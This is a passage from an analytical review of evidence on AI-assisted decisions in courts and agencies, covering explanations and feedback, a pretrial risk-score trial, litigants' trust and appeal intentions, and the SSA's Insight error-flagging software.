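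When people received explanations but no feedback, the person and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When people received both, the pair did better by 0.30 standard deviations, but the range of uncertainty included zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

This pattern may arise because people need both reasons and feedback to learn which alerts to trust. Suppose a caseworker sees fifty fraud alerts that each cite an unstable income, which sounds like a sensible reason. If she later learns that most of the flagged claims were legitimate, she can begin to discount that reason while still taking alerts about false addresses seriously. She couldn't make that distinction without feedback, and if the alerts gave no reasons, she would learn only that they are often wrong.

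However, none of the studies assigned feedback at random, and only 24 of the 370 results came from people who had both feedback and explanations. The studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, though the direction of the pattern stayed the same when Berger and colleagues accounted for the other recorded study features. The figure of −0.31 doesn't show that explanations caused the loss, because it doesn't compare explained advice with the same advice unexplained.

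Research on predicting reoffending also suggests that feedback matters. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores and judges, discusses a 2018 experiment by Dressel and Farid in which untrained people predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, the commercial tool at issue in the *Loomis* case. Participants learned after each case whether they had been right. In later studies that withheld this information, people predicted considerably less accurately.

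Court staff and judges usually don't get this feedback either. A clerk who rejects a timely appeal hears about the mistake only if the litigant complains. A judge who keeps someone in jail never learns what that person would have done if released. For deadline alerts, at least, a court could provide feedback by rechecking a sample of files each month and sending clerks the results. It could also use those results to calculate the precision of its alerts.

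### Explanations that persuade

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which participants accepted AI advice more readily when it came with an explanation but were no more accurate. This result is much like the one in the invented table.

A later experiment, *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), helps explain why. Explanations improved people's understanding of the AI, seemed useful to them and increased their trust, and these gains partly accounted for an increase in overreliance. People who found the explanations useful were less likely to reject advice, whether it was good or bad, so the benefit and the harm cancelled out. They were also more confident in their answers after seeing the advice and explanations.

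People who scored higher on an objective measure of how well they understood the AI's inputs performed better. A court could therefore test its explanations by asking clerks to predict what the software will do with a new case. But this result is only a correlation, and careful people may be better at both understanding an explanation and deciding a case.

*Knowing (Not) to Know* reports more favourable results from two experiments with experts in the field the tasks came from. The experts made a series of predictions and could hand any of them over to an AI. Those who had received a general explanation of the AI's logic at the start judged their own ability more accurately, so they handed over more tasks and chose better which ones to hand over.

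Clerks make a similar choice when they decide which alerts to accept without opening the file. A general explanation at a training session might help them see, for instance, that they are better than the software at reading handwritten receipts and worse at counting days across public holidays. This takes less of their time than reading a reason on every alert. But the experiments measured how well experts divided the work, and the benefit might be smaller where staff must review every case.

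An explanation's tone may influence people as well as its content. In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (Okoso, Yang and Baba, 2025), 215 online participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. They first saw only the defendant's profile, then an AI's risk score and reasons in a neutral tone, and finally the same content in an assigned tone, such as formal, authoritative or humorous. The effect of tone on their predictions depended on participants' characteristics. Across the study's three tasks, which also covered films and controversial topics, older people were more susceptible to tone.

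The experiment cannot show what the reasons contributed, because participants never saw the score without them. Everyone also saw the neutral version first, so some changes may have come from considering the same defendant again. Still, a court that lets a language model phrase its alerts should probably standardize the wording, because staff may otherwise respond differently to two alerts with the same content.

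### A parole experiment with a bias chart

Daish and colleagues also ran their own experiment on a legal decision. They recruited 48 people online who had no special expertise. Each participant read short profiles based on COMPAS records from Broward County, Florida, and decided whether to grant parole. Participants decided 8 cases unaided, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart.

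The chart showed how biased the AI supposedly was against one ethnic group and which inputs contributed to the bias. It was a general explanation, or really a warning about the system, and did not explain the recommendation in the case at hand. Daish and colleagues simulated the recommendations, which were right exactly half the time, and used a random number generator to make the charts.

| | Unaided | Recommendation | Recommendation and chart |
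|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Parole refusals that were correct | 45.3% | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Agreement with the AI | n/a | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| Gap in accuracy between ethnic groups | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Overall accuracy barely changed, and the small drop in agreement with the AI was not statistically significant. The chart made the system harder to use. The study's main claim is that the chart made decisions fairer, since the gap in accuracy between black and white candidates fell by more than half. A refusal counted as correct if the person went on to reoffend.

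The fairness result has a problem. Daish and colleagues measured the size of each participant's gap, ignoring its direction, and chance alone produces large gaps when people decide only a few cases. An unbiased participant who is right 60% of the time would show an average gap of about 27 points over four black and four white candidates, 19 over eight of each, and 14 over sixteen of each. The observed gaps of 26.6, 16.7 and 11.1 points follow this pattern closely. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the differing numbers of cases would not distort their results, but this simple calculation suggests that those differences could explain most of the apparent improvement.

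The figures for correct refusals are also puzzling. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so anyone whose refusals were right less than half the time must also have been right less than half the time overall. Yet unaided participants were right 60% of the time overall. Participants who refused parole only once or twice and happened to be wrong may have distorted the averages.

The experiment is also a poor test of overreliance because the AI was no more accurate than chance. Participants who noticed this had good reason to ignore the AI, whether or not they saw a chart. A new experiment could give each participant the same number of cases in each condition and use software that is right in, say, three cases out of four.

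Older experiments with lay participants tested advice on its own. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one by Green and Chen (2019), in which people who saw an algorithm's assessment of a defendant predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm. The advice reduced false alarms for both black and white defendants, but its effects for high-risk defendants differed by race. In a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their prediction after seeing the advice in only 7% of cases. Later tests of advice on real defendants have not shown even this modest gain in accuracy.

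### A judge with an open score

The best field evidence comes from a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool with a public points table, in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court staff calculated the scores for every arrested person at a first hearing, but the judge received a printout only if the case number was even. The printout showed the scores, a recommendation, and the person's age and criminal history, on which they were based.

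The judge then chose mainly between a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, and cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it. The increase of 5.6 points is too large to put down to chance. But counting how often judges "follow" a tool, without a comparison group, would credit it with many decisions they would have made anyway.

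The printout had almost no effect on how often the judge set cash bail (25.2% of cases without it, 25.6% with it). It did change which defendants had to pay, but these rates don't show whether the judge chose them any better.

This is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a defendant given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. The trial gets around the problem by randomisation. Call a decision wrong if the judge gives a signature bond to someone who then misses court, or demands cash from someone who would have turned up without it. The share of defendants who would turn up on a signature bond should be about the same in both groups, since only the case number separated them. If fewer of these people receive a signature bond in one group, then more of them must have faced an unnecessary demand for cash. So

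change in error rate = change in share released who missed court − change in share released who turned up,

where "released" means given a signature bond. The first term counts extra mistaken releases, and a fall in the second reveals extra needless bail.

Imai and colleagues reported that, of 943 defendants without a printout, 218 received a signature bond and missed court, and 487 received one and turned up. Among the 948 with a printout, the numbers were 221 and 484. With the printout, the share who received a bond and missed court was 0.19 percentage points higher, and the share who received one and turned up was 0.59 points lower. The error rate was therefore 0.78 points higher, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data and more refined methods, also found no significant change in correct decisions for missed court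 dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. Their results were no better when they looked at the judge's departures from the recommendation.

As with the invented table, agreement increased without any gain in accuracy. A more persuasive printout might even have done harm, because Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the tool every time would have led to more unnecessary bail. The tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, compared with the judge's 25%.

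### What the trial says about openness

The trial tests only indirectly whether it helps to show a judge how a score was produced. The judge received the scores, the recommendation and the supporting facts together, or none of them. The trial therefore compared unaided decisions with decisions made with explained advice, and omitted the three-group design's third group, which receives advice without an explanation.

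The null result therefore has several possible explanations. The facts on the printout may have added nothing. They may have helped the judge reject bad recommendations that would have been more persuasive with only a score, in which case showing the facts prevented harm that the trial could not detect. Or the judge may have already known most of the facts, because every case included a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes supplied details about criminal history or ties to the community.

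The trial also measured only what defendants did afterwards. If a lawyer saw on the printout that a missed court date belonged to someone else and had the record corrected, that would be a benefit of openness, but it would barely change the average error rate unless such mistakes were common.

A direct test would give some judges only the scores and others the scores with the nine facts and the points for each. At least when the defendants are invented, the test could also include a few records with deliberate mistakes to see which judges notice them.

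### How a trial can change the judge

Taking part in an experiment can also change how a judge responds to a tool. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, point out that a single judge took part in the Dane County trial and saw the printout in only about half the cases. The judge might have paid little attention to it in order to treat all defendants consistently, and might have relied on it more if every case had come with one.

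Raji and Liu express this as a simple model, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose the chance that a judge follows a recommendation she disagrees with is 20%, plus 0.4 times the share of cases in which she sees one. That chance is 40% if she sees recommendations in half of her cases and 60% if she sees them in all. Suppose also that the tool would set bail 10 percentage points more often than she would. Recommendations would then raise her use of bail by 4 points in a trial that shows them in half of her cases, and by 6 points under full adoption.

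Other reactions could bias the estimate in the opposite direction. A judge who can act on only a limited number of warnings may respond less to each as she receives more, so a trial that shows her half of them would overstate the effect of full adoption. A judge who sees the tool make mistakes may start ignoring its warnings, as doctors learn to ignore alerts, so the result would depend on how accurate the tested version was.

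Imai and colleagues tested whether seeing the printout in one case affected the judge's decisions in later cases, and found no significant evidence that it did. Raji and Liu reply that this test reshuffles the order of cases but keeps the overall share with a printout the same, so it cannot detect a reaction to that share. This seems right, but it shows only that the trial could have missed such a reaction. When Raji and Liu used the Dane County data to simulate different ways of assigning printouts, the estimated effect changed up to tenfold for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. The simulations relied on assumptions about how judges behave, and nobody has yet observed real judges reacting this way.

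They propose randomising judges as well as cases, so that some judges always see the tool's output and others never do. This design would suit tests of explanations particularly well, because a clerk who has learned from explained alerts that the software uses the wrong date will remember it when the next alert arrives without an explanation. But such a trial needs many judges or clerks, since any two may differ for reasons unrelated to the software.

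### Risk scores in other courts

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi likewise conclude that tools of this kind have had at most modest effects on pretrial release and sentencing decisions. They did not search the literature exhaustively, and most of the studies they found are American. They discuss a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 non-randomised studies, in which the odds of incarceration were 37% lower and the odds of reoffending 15% lower where courts used risk tools. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

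The effects may be modest partly because the scores are only moderately informative. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who goes on to reoffend or miss court has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who does neither. Random scores would give 50%. One review found values between 64% and 73% for six pretrial tools, including the Public Safety Assessment. Even a judge who understood such a score perfectly would learn only a limited amount from it.

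Judges also often depart from the tools' recommendations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no evidence of overreliance in these studies, and note that the recommendations' influence faded over time in the one by Stevenson and Doleac. But frequent disagreement does not prove that judges disagree in the right cases. A judge who rejected three in ten recommendations at random would still follow about seven in ten of the wrong ones.

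Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) found that a minority of the 62 judges studied made better decisions than the algorithm when they overruled it. Like the call screeners in Allegheny County, these judges seem to have made good use of facts outside the score, such as aggravating circumstances. Less successful judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although such an address was a poor predictor of risk.

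These findings may not carry over to clerks. A bail judge hears from lawyers on both sides and must decide every case, while a clerk with a long queue may see only the alert and can often finish the task by accepting it.

### Experiments with sitting judges

Professional judges have taken part in experiments. In a study by Klerman and Spamann (2024), which *Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeats with language models, judges decided a case while the researchers varied the precedent and how sympathetic a party appeared. The judges paid little attention to the law, and sympathy did not sway them. Other experiments have found that judges are susceptible to anchoring, which MacKenzie warns about with risk scores. Before the Dane County trial, researchers had also used surveys with hypothetical cases to study how risk scores affect judges.

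None of the studies Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe gave sitting judges the same AI advice with and without an explanation. The Dane County trial comes closest, but it had only one judge and no group that saw the score alone. So there is still no good experimental evidence on whether explanations help judges catch wrong alerts.

Such an experiment would be feasible. Researchers could write case files with a known right answer, add a warning such as "the draft does not address the limitation period" to some of them, and make some of the warnings wrong. They could then explain the warnings to half of the judges. Because the right answers would be known, the researchers would not have to wait for appeals, as they would in the trial that one of the UK judges imagined.

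The number of judges needed depends on the size of the effect researchers want to detect. Suppose judges catch 40% of wrong warnings without an explanation. To have a good chance of detecting a rise to 60% with one, researchers would need about 95 decisions on wrong warnings in each group. If each judge saw two wrong warnings, that would take 48 judges per group, or somewhat more if judges who miss one tend to miss the other. To detect a rise to 45%, researchers would need more than 1,500 decisions in each group.

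## Experiments with people affected by the decision

After a judge or clerk acts on an alert, the affected person must decide whether to accept the result or challenge it. In most of the experiments described here, people trusted a decision more when it came with an explanation, and in a recent study of court rulings they were also less inclined to appeal. That is desirable when the ruling is right, but people who don't appeal a wrong ruling may give up their only means of correcting it.

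### Losing a case with and without an explanation

Researchers from University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. According to the November 2026 ResponseSource press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, some participants read how the AI worked (a process explanation), some read how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation), and the rest received no explanation. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

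| Average rating | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust (confidence that the process is reliable) | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Affective trust (emotional confidence in the process) | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (process), 4.33 (outcome) |

Even with an explanation, participants were on average more inclined to appeal than not, since the middle of the scale is 4.

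The process explanation lowered participants' intention to appeal by 0.80 points, and the outcome explanation lowered it by a similar 0.93. The process explanation is general and contains nothing about the participant's own case, so people who received it cannot have used it to check that the ruling was sound. It may have given them another good reason not to appeal, for instance if it described careful testing. The press release doesn't quote the explanations, so it is hard to say how much their content mattered.

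The researchers think explanations raised trust mainly because people felt respected. Perceived respect accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. Such percentages come from a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into steps. Suppose an explanation raises people's rating of how respectfully the court treated them by 1 point, and each extra point goes with 0.9 points more cognitive trust. Respect would then account for 0.9 of the 1.4-point rise in cognitive trust, or 64%.

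A well-known weakness of this kind of analysis is that researchers can't control who feels respected, even though they decide who gets an explanation. A participant who already trusts the court may rate it as respectful for that reason, which would produce the same numbers. The researchers could test the effect of respect separately by sending some participants a polite letter that acknowledges their disappointment and doesn't mention the AI. If that letter raised trust about as much as the explanations did, the information in the explanations would hardly matter.

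### Visas, welfare fraud and police advice

In the Dutch experiments reported in Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), participants read about either a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, or a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more. The experiments tested two aspects of transparency: whether outsiders could access the algorithm and whether somebody explained it. Explanation had the larger effect on trust, but the effects of transparency were not consistent between the two scenarios.

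The effect also partly extended to trust in the human official. This could be a problem for a claimant flagged for fraud. An explanation of the software doesn't show whether the caseworker opened her file, so she might put more trust in a caseworker who never checked it.

Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*, again found that explanations increased trust. Unlike Grimmelikhuijsen, they found that accessibility was also important. FORRT's database of replications therefore records the outcome as mixed in its entry *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*. The disagreement matters to courts because it bears on whether publishing a system's rules would increase public trust.

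Two experiments on software that police use to give people recommendations found that explanations in any form increased trust. *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), an early summary of this work, calls the increase "major" and reports little variation between types of explanation. In the second experiment, with 1,005 people, adding advice on how to get the outcome they wanted had a small further effect. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, suggest that people may respond to the visible effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. This fits the Dublin finding about respect but is also a reason for caution, because an agency can visibly try to explain without giving anyone useful information.

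Explanations do not always increase trust. In some research on AI systems that allocate resources, transparency had no overall effect, and whether people got what they wanted mattered much more.

### Earlier work on perceived justice

Some of these questions come from research on companies' decisions. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, 2018) tested four styles of explanation for automated decisions such as a refused loan, a refused promotion or a frozen bank account. The four styles were feature attributions, counterfactuals, descriptions of a similar past case, and statistics about people of the same age, sex or occupation.

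In the lab, 19 people talked through 15 invented cases. Many disliked the statistics, and one complained that a refusal was "just simply reducing a human being to a percentage". Participants could also understand the information without finding that it justified the result. One understood each point but could not see how they added up to the decision, and another thought comparisons with other people were "not reasons for why you'd make a decision". Kolářová and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that explanations for the people affected should include reasons that justify the decision.

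Counterfactual explanations made some refusals easier to accept. One participant approved of turning down a loan applicant because the explanation showed that £2,000 more income or a smaller loan would have changed the decision. That is reasonable if the bank has the applicant's income right. If it has recorded £20,000 instead of £30,000, an applicant who knows the true figure might notice the error from the same explanation. The participants couldn't, because they were judging strangers whose real incomes they didn't know.

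Binns and colleagues then ran two online experiments. In one, 325 people each saw one style of explanation, or none, across a series of cases. In the other, 65 people compared all four styles for the same applicant. People who could compare styles rated decisions explained by a similar past case as less fair, especially when compared with counterfactual explanations, but these differences mostly disappeared when each person saw only one style. The single-style experiment is the better guide to what a litigant would think, because a litigant normally gets one letter from one court.

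These results don't contradict the Dublin study. The published tests of the single-style experiment apparently compare the four styles only with each other, not with the group that got no explanation, so they don't show whether any explanation is better than none.

Binns and colleagues also deliberately ignored whether an explanation was faithful to the model. They wrote the explanations themselves instead of taking them from a working model, and measured only how people reacted. An agency that chose its explanations by this measure could pick one that seemed fair to people but was untrue.

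### What fewer appeals mean

One participant in the research for *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020) said, "You need the explanation to make the appeal." Another pointed out that an explanation might show someone there is no reason to appeal. Both effects are useful, and a good explanation would help some people appeal and show others that they have no reason to.

The average intention to appeal cannot show whether this has happened. Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable rulings, 100 of them wrong, and half of the losing parties would appeal if they received no explanation. The numbers below are invented.

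| | No explanation | Reassuring explanation | Explanation that exposes errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals against right rulings (of 900) | 450 | 360 | 270 |
| Appeals against wrong rulings (of 100) | 50 | 40 | 70 |
| All appeals | 500 | 400 | 340 |
| Share of appeals that deserve to succeed | 10% | 10% | 21% |

The reassuring explanation makes everyone less likely to appeal, by the same amount. The second explanation shows some people that the ruling was right and others that it was wrong. Both reduce appeals, but the second reduces them more. A researcher who measured only appeals would correctly prefer the second explanation here, but wouldn't learn why it was better, and with other numbers could easily prefer the reassuring one. For example, if the second explanation had led to 400 appeals against correct rulings, it would have produced more appeals than the reassuring one while still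 correcting 30 more errors.

An explanation that only reassures people can still be worthwhile. In the table, it prevents 100 appeals and leaves 10 more wrong rulings in place, assuming that every appeal against a wrong ruling succeeds. Counting only these effects, the court and the parties gain overall if a wrong ruling does less than ten times as much harm as an appeal costs. That might be true of a ruling about a small filing fee, but hardly of one that leads to an eviction or the loss of a disability benefit.

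None of these studies reports varying whether the decision was correct or testing whether people could find a mistake in it. The Dublin press release doesn't mention whether the imagined ruling was correct. In the cases Binns and colleagues used, every decision went against the person it affected, there was no right answer to compare it with, and participants had no option to appeal.

People who say they would appeal an imaginary ruling also may not file an appeal in a real case. Participants in an online study don't depend on the ruling to pay their rent, have no deadline to meet, and don't know more about the case than the court does, as a real party might. Evidence from real cases is scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI in UK justice, identified no study of how AI assistance affected the people whose cases were triaged, advised on or decided with it.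 Evaluations had relied on system operators' own reports of time saved and satisfaction.

### An experiment with right and wrong rulings

A better experiment would vary whether the ruling is correct as well as the explanation. Each participant could play the litigant with the late-appeal alert and receive the court's letter and the website's receipt. Half would get a receipt dated 4 June, which makes the rejection wrong, and the other half would get one dated 8 June, which makes it right. Within each half, the researchers would randomly assign participants to receive no explanation, a polite letter without information, a general explanation, or a specific explanation with the dates and their source.

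Participants should have something to lose. If half of the rulings are wrong, researchers could charge €2 for an appeal and pay €4 when it succeeds. Someone who appealed at random would then break even on average, so only people who could tell right rulings from wrong ones would profit. Researchers would also ask participants to point out any mistake, because a person can appeal for a bad reason and win.

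The main result would be the gap between the share of people who appeal wrong rulings and the share who appeal right ones. In the table above, that gap is zero without an explanation, zero with the reassuring explanation, and 40 percentage points with the explanation that exposes errors. An explanation that works should also raise trust in right rulings and lower it in wrong ones. If trust rises equally in both, the explanation has not helped people tell whether their own ruling is right.

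A study of ordinary size could do this. Comparing one kind of explanation with none would take about 800 people, slightly fewer than took part in the Dublin study, with about 200 in each of the four groups. That would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point change in the gap, assuming about half of participants appeal. Testing all four versions of the letter would take about 1,600 people.

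A court could run a similar trial on real letters. Where the law already entitles people to an explanation, the court could compare two kinds of explanation instead of giving some people none. It would need independent reviewers to recheck a random sample of its decisions, including those that nobody appealed. Otherwise, it would count a wrong ruling as a success whenever the litigant accepted it.

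The share of appeals that succeed is easier to measure, but it can rise even when fewer errors are corrected. If an explanation cut appeals against correct rulings from 450 to 100 and appeals against wrong rulings from 50 to 30, the success rate would rise from 10% to 23%, but 20 more errors would go uncorrected.

### The value of feeling fairly treated

One objection is that this argument treats an explanation as a tool for finding errors and ignores people whose cases were correctly decided against them, such as the 900 in the invented court. An explanation may spare these people legal fees and months of worry, and let them accept a result they dislike without feeling dismissed by a machine. Some participants in *A cold, technical decision-maker* valued explanations as a sign of respect, whether or not they helped correct mistakes. Dignitarian and relational theories of procedure support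 this view.

This is a good reason to explain decisions even when nobody will appeal, but a weaker reason to welcome a drop in appeals, because a person can feel respected by a court that has made a serious mistake in her case. A litigant who drops an appeal she filed on time after reading a friendly paragraph about how carefully the AI works has been treated worse than she realizes. Binns and colleagues raised a similar concern about explanations that exploit cognitive biases to inflate people's sense of justice.

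The evidence so far suggests that courts can often help people find errors without losing much of their trust. If the type of explanation makes little difference to trust, as in the police experiments, a court can choose the type that best exposes errors. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes using AI to write refusals that tell each person what evidence an appeal would need. In the late-appeal case, the letter could ask for proof that the notice reached the court by 4 June. A litigant with a website receipt from on or before that date would know that she should appeal, and one whose receipt is dated 8 June would know that she probably shouldn't. The letter should also name the rule that sets the time limit, so that she can check whether the court applied the right one.

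## An audited alert system: Insight in US disability appeals

Insight, the software that SSA staff use to find errors in disability decisions, is one of the few court or agency alert systems with published figures on how well it works. The SSA Office of the Inspector General brought together the agency's performance figures and surveyed users for its 2019 audit, *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies*. Most of the figures come from the first months of use, and SSA collected them itself.

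### Disability claims and the five-step test

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays benefits to people who cannot work because of a condition that has lasted or should last at least a year, or that is likely to be fatal. A state office makes the first decision and reconsiders it on request. After a second refusal, the claimant can have a hearing before an administrative law judge, then ask SSA's Appeals Council to review the judge's decision, and finally go to federal court. The Appeals Council can decide the case itself or remand it (send it back to a judge).

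Officials ask up to five questions in a fixed order:

1. Does the claimant already earn more than a set amount from work? If so, they refuse the claim.
2. Does she have a severe medical condition? If not, they refuse it.
3. Is the condition as serious as those on SSA's list? If so, she counts as disabled.
4. Can she still do her previous work? If so, they refuse the claim.
5. Can she do any other work, given her age, education and experience? If not, she counts as disabled.

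To answer the last two questions, the judge must also determine the most the claimant can still do despite her condition, which SSA calls her residual functional capacity.

This fixed order made Insight much easier to build. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) explains that staff write decisions from templates that put the same findings in the same order, so the software can reliably locate each one. Kurt Glaze, an SSA lawyer interested in computer science, proposed Insight in 2015 and created it, and his coauthor Gerald Ray was a senior executive in the office that developed it. Their involvement makes the chapter a good source on Insight's design but a less independent one on how well it worked.

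### How Insight checks a decision

In SSA's hearing offices, a judge writes instructions, a decision writer turns them into a draft, and the judge reviews the draft. The writer can run Insight on the draft before giving it to the judge. At the Appeals Council, analysts run Insight on decisions that judges have issued, then recommend what the Council should do.

The software first extracts the findings and reasons from the text, then retrieves facts about the claimant from SSA's case records, such as her date of birth and earlier claims. It uses fixed rules and statistical models to check for about 30 possible quality issues, most of which are contradictions within the decision or departures from SSA policy. The user sees a flag for each possible issue it finds, with links to the relevant policy.

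Insight does not propose a remedy. According to Glaze and colleagues, SSA trains its staff to treat the flags only as a starting point for further analysis, and an on-screen reminder repeats this.

The same appeals office was more cautious with a model that estimated the chance of an award of benefits. It used the estimates to decide which cases staff should work on first, but hid them from the officials deciding the cases to avoid influencing the outcome. The model picked out about 10% of cases as likely awards, but only 2.5% to 3% of cases usually ended in a fully favourable decision. If those rates applied to the same cases, at most three in ten of its predicted awards could have been right. Analysts could not have checked these predictions as easily as a flag about a contradiction, which they can check by rereading the decision.

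### A flag about the claimant's age

Glaze and colleagues mention a check on whether an age-related rule cited in a decision fits the claimant. Suppose a claimant born on 14 March 1966 says she became unable to work on 1 June 2015, when she was 49. The draft decision, dated 9 October 2018, finds that she can do only sedentary work and refuses her claim under a rule for people aged 45 to 49.

The software takes the two dates and the cited rule from the draft, and her date of birth from the case records. It calculates that she was 49 at the start of the period and 52 at the end. The cited rule stops applying at 50, so the writer sees a flag and a link to the policy on age.

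The mistake could make her lose the claim. Under SSA's rules, people generally count as disabled from the age of 50 if they can do only sedentary work and have no skills or recent training that would lead to a skilled sedentary job. So the draft may be right about the first nine months but wrong about the period after her birthday in March 2016.

But the flag could also be wrong. If she was born in 1969 and somebody mistyped the year, she was still 49 when the judge decided the case. Or her claim may depend on insurance that ended on 31 December 2015. She would then have to show that she was disabled by that date, when she was 49, and the draft would have cited the right rule. Insight lists her date of birth and the date her insurance ended in its case summary, so the writer can check both possibilities quickly. Software that automatically replaced the cited rule would sometimes put an error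 into a correct decision.

Some flags are harder to trace. Suppose a draft finds severe arthritis in the claimant's hands but describes her remaining abilities without any limit on using her hands. If a statistical model flags the draft, the policy link shows the standard the draft may have broken, but not the words that triggered the flag. The user can still compare the two passages, because the flag concerns a document already on the screen. This is a major advantage over a fraud or risk score, which may leave the user with no idea which records to check.

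Insight also includes a real version of the late-appeal alert. According to the audit, Insight calculates the last day for requesting the Appeals Council's review, allowing for weekends and federal holidays, and raises an alert if the request's recorded date of receipt suggests that it was late. Claimants generally have 60 days from when they receive a decision, and SSA presumes that they received it within five days of the date on the notice unless they show otherwise. If a letter took twelve days to arrive, a deadline based on that presumption would be a week too early. An analyst would need to see the presumption on the screen, and the claimant would need a chance to say when the letter came.

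### What the agency measured

The appeals office started with a voluntary pilot in January 2017, in which 46 analysts used Insight on 660 decisions. In August it offered the software to all its analysts and adjudicators (the judges and officers who act on analysts' recommendations). It then studied about 50,000 cases from the first five months. Analysts used Insight 55% to 60% of the time and adjudicators about 25%.

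| Analysts' cases | With Insight | Without Insight |
|---|---|---|
| Errors recorded per case | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Cases an adjudicator returned for quality problems | 12.6% | 21.5% |

Users also finished cases 4.7 days sooner on average, after the office adjusted for some common causes of delay.

The first row is hard to interpret. In 100 cases, users recorded about 90 errors and non-users about 70, but the audit doesn't report how many of the extra 20 were real. An analyst who accepted every false flag would also record more errors.

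The second row is better evidence because another person judged the analyst's work, but the two judgments were not always independent. If an analyst and an adjudicator both relied on the same wrong flag, the adjudicator would have no reason to return the case.

A second study examined Insight's flags for only two of about 30 quality issues and found that each flag was right more than 86% of the time. That is far better than the 47% precision of the invented draft checker described earlier, but it doesn't show how many errors Insight missed. One user told the auditor that he had found several legal errors in a decision that Insight had not flagged.

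### Why the comparison cannot show that Insight worked

Analysts chose whether to use Insight, and careful analysts may have chosen it more often. The following invented figures assume that the software had no effect. Two groups of analysts each handle 1,000 cases. Adjudicators return 7% of the first group's cases and 26% of the second group's, whether or not the analyst used Insight. The first group uses Insight in 80% of its cases and the second in 35%.

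| | With Insight | Without Insight |
|---|---|---|
| First group: cases (returned) | 800 (56) | 200 (14) |
| Second group: cases (returned) | 350 (91) | 650 (169) |
| Total: cases (returned) | 1,150 (147) | 850 (183) |
| Share returned | 12.8% | 21.5% |

These shares are almost the same as the real ones, and overall use, at 57.5%, is within the range the office reported. Software with no effect could therefore have produced the same figures, though this doesn't show that Insight was useless.

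Differences between the cases could also have skewed the comparison. In November 2018 Insight still did not work on partially favourable decisions or dismissals. If the study counted those among the cases without Insight, it compared different kinds of work. Users may also have avoided Insight in difficult cases. In the auditor's survey, only 87 of 274 users said they ran it in every case.

SSA introduced Insight to its hearing offices in stages, starting with five sites in September 2017 and reaching the last offices a year later. If SSA had chosen the order at random and recorded decision quality at every office, it could have fairly compared offices using Insight with those still waiting for it, as in the controlled experiments described earlier. Instead, it mainly counted how often staff ran the software and which flags appeared. Staff ran it 6,636 times between April and August 2018,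 but that total includes repeated runs on the same decision.

Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that formal evaluations of how Insight affects accuracy and remands have been limited. Yet they conclude that its release has "proven" that AI working with staff can significantly improve on staff alone. The published comparisons are encouraging but don't prove this claim.

### The unknown effect on remands

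SSA wanted Insight to catch errors before judges issued their decisions, so that the Appeals Council would remand fewer cases. The software was part of a plan to reduce a backlog that had passed 1.1 million hearings in 2016, when the average hearing took 543 days to process. A remand makes the wait longer. By the time of the audit, SSA had spent more than $3.4 million on Insight.

SSA had not tracked remands against the use of Insight, so the auditor could not determine whether they had fallen. In February 2019, SSA told the auditor that the software could not guarantee a reduction, since many factors affect whether the Council remands a case. SSA needed a comparison group to separate Insight's effect from those other factors.

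SSA's rollout made a reduction in remands even less likely at first, because it required decision writers to use Insight only for fully favourable decisions. These give claimants everything they asked for, so claimants have little reason to appeal. The Appeals Council does check a random sample of favourable decisions before SSA pays, but in 2014 and 2015 that sample covered only 1.6% of them. Even if Insight had removed every error from these drafts, the total number of remands might barely have changed.

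SSA meant to use remands as a measure of success, but because both decision writers and the Council's analysts use Insight, remands can rise even when decisions improve. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 decisions the Council reviews contain a serious error, and that its analysts find half of them. The Council remands 100 cases. If Insight helps writers reduce the faulty decisions to 180, but also helps analysts find 60% of them, remands rise to 108.

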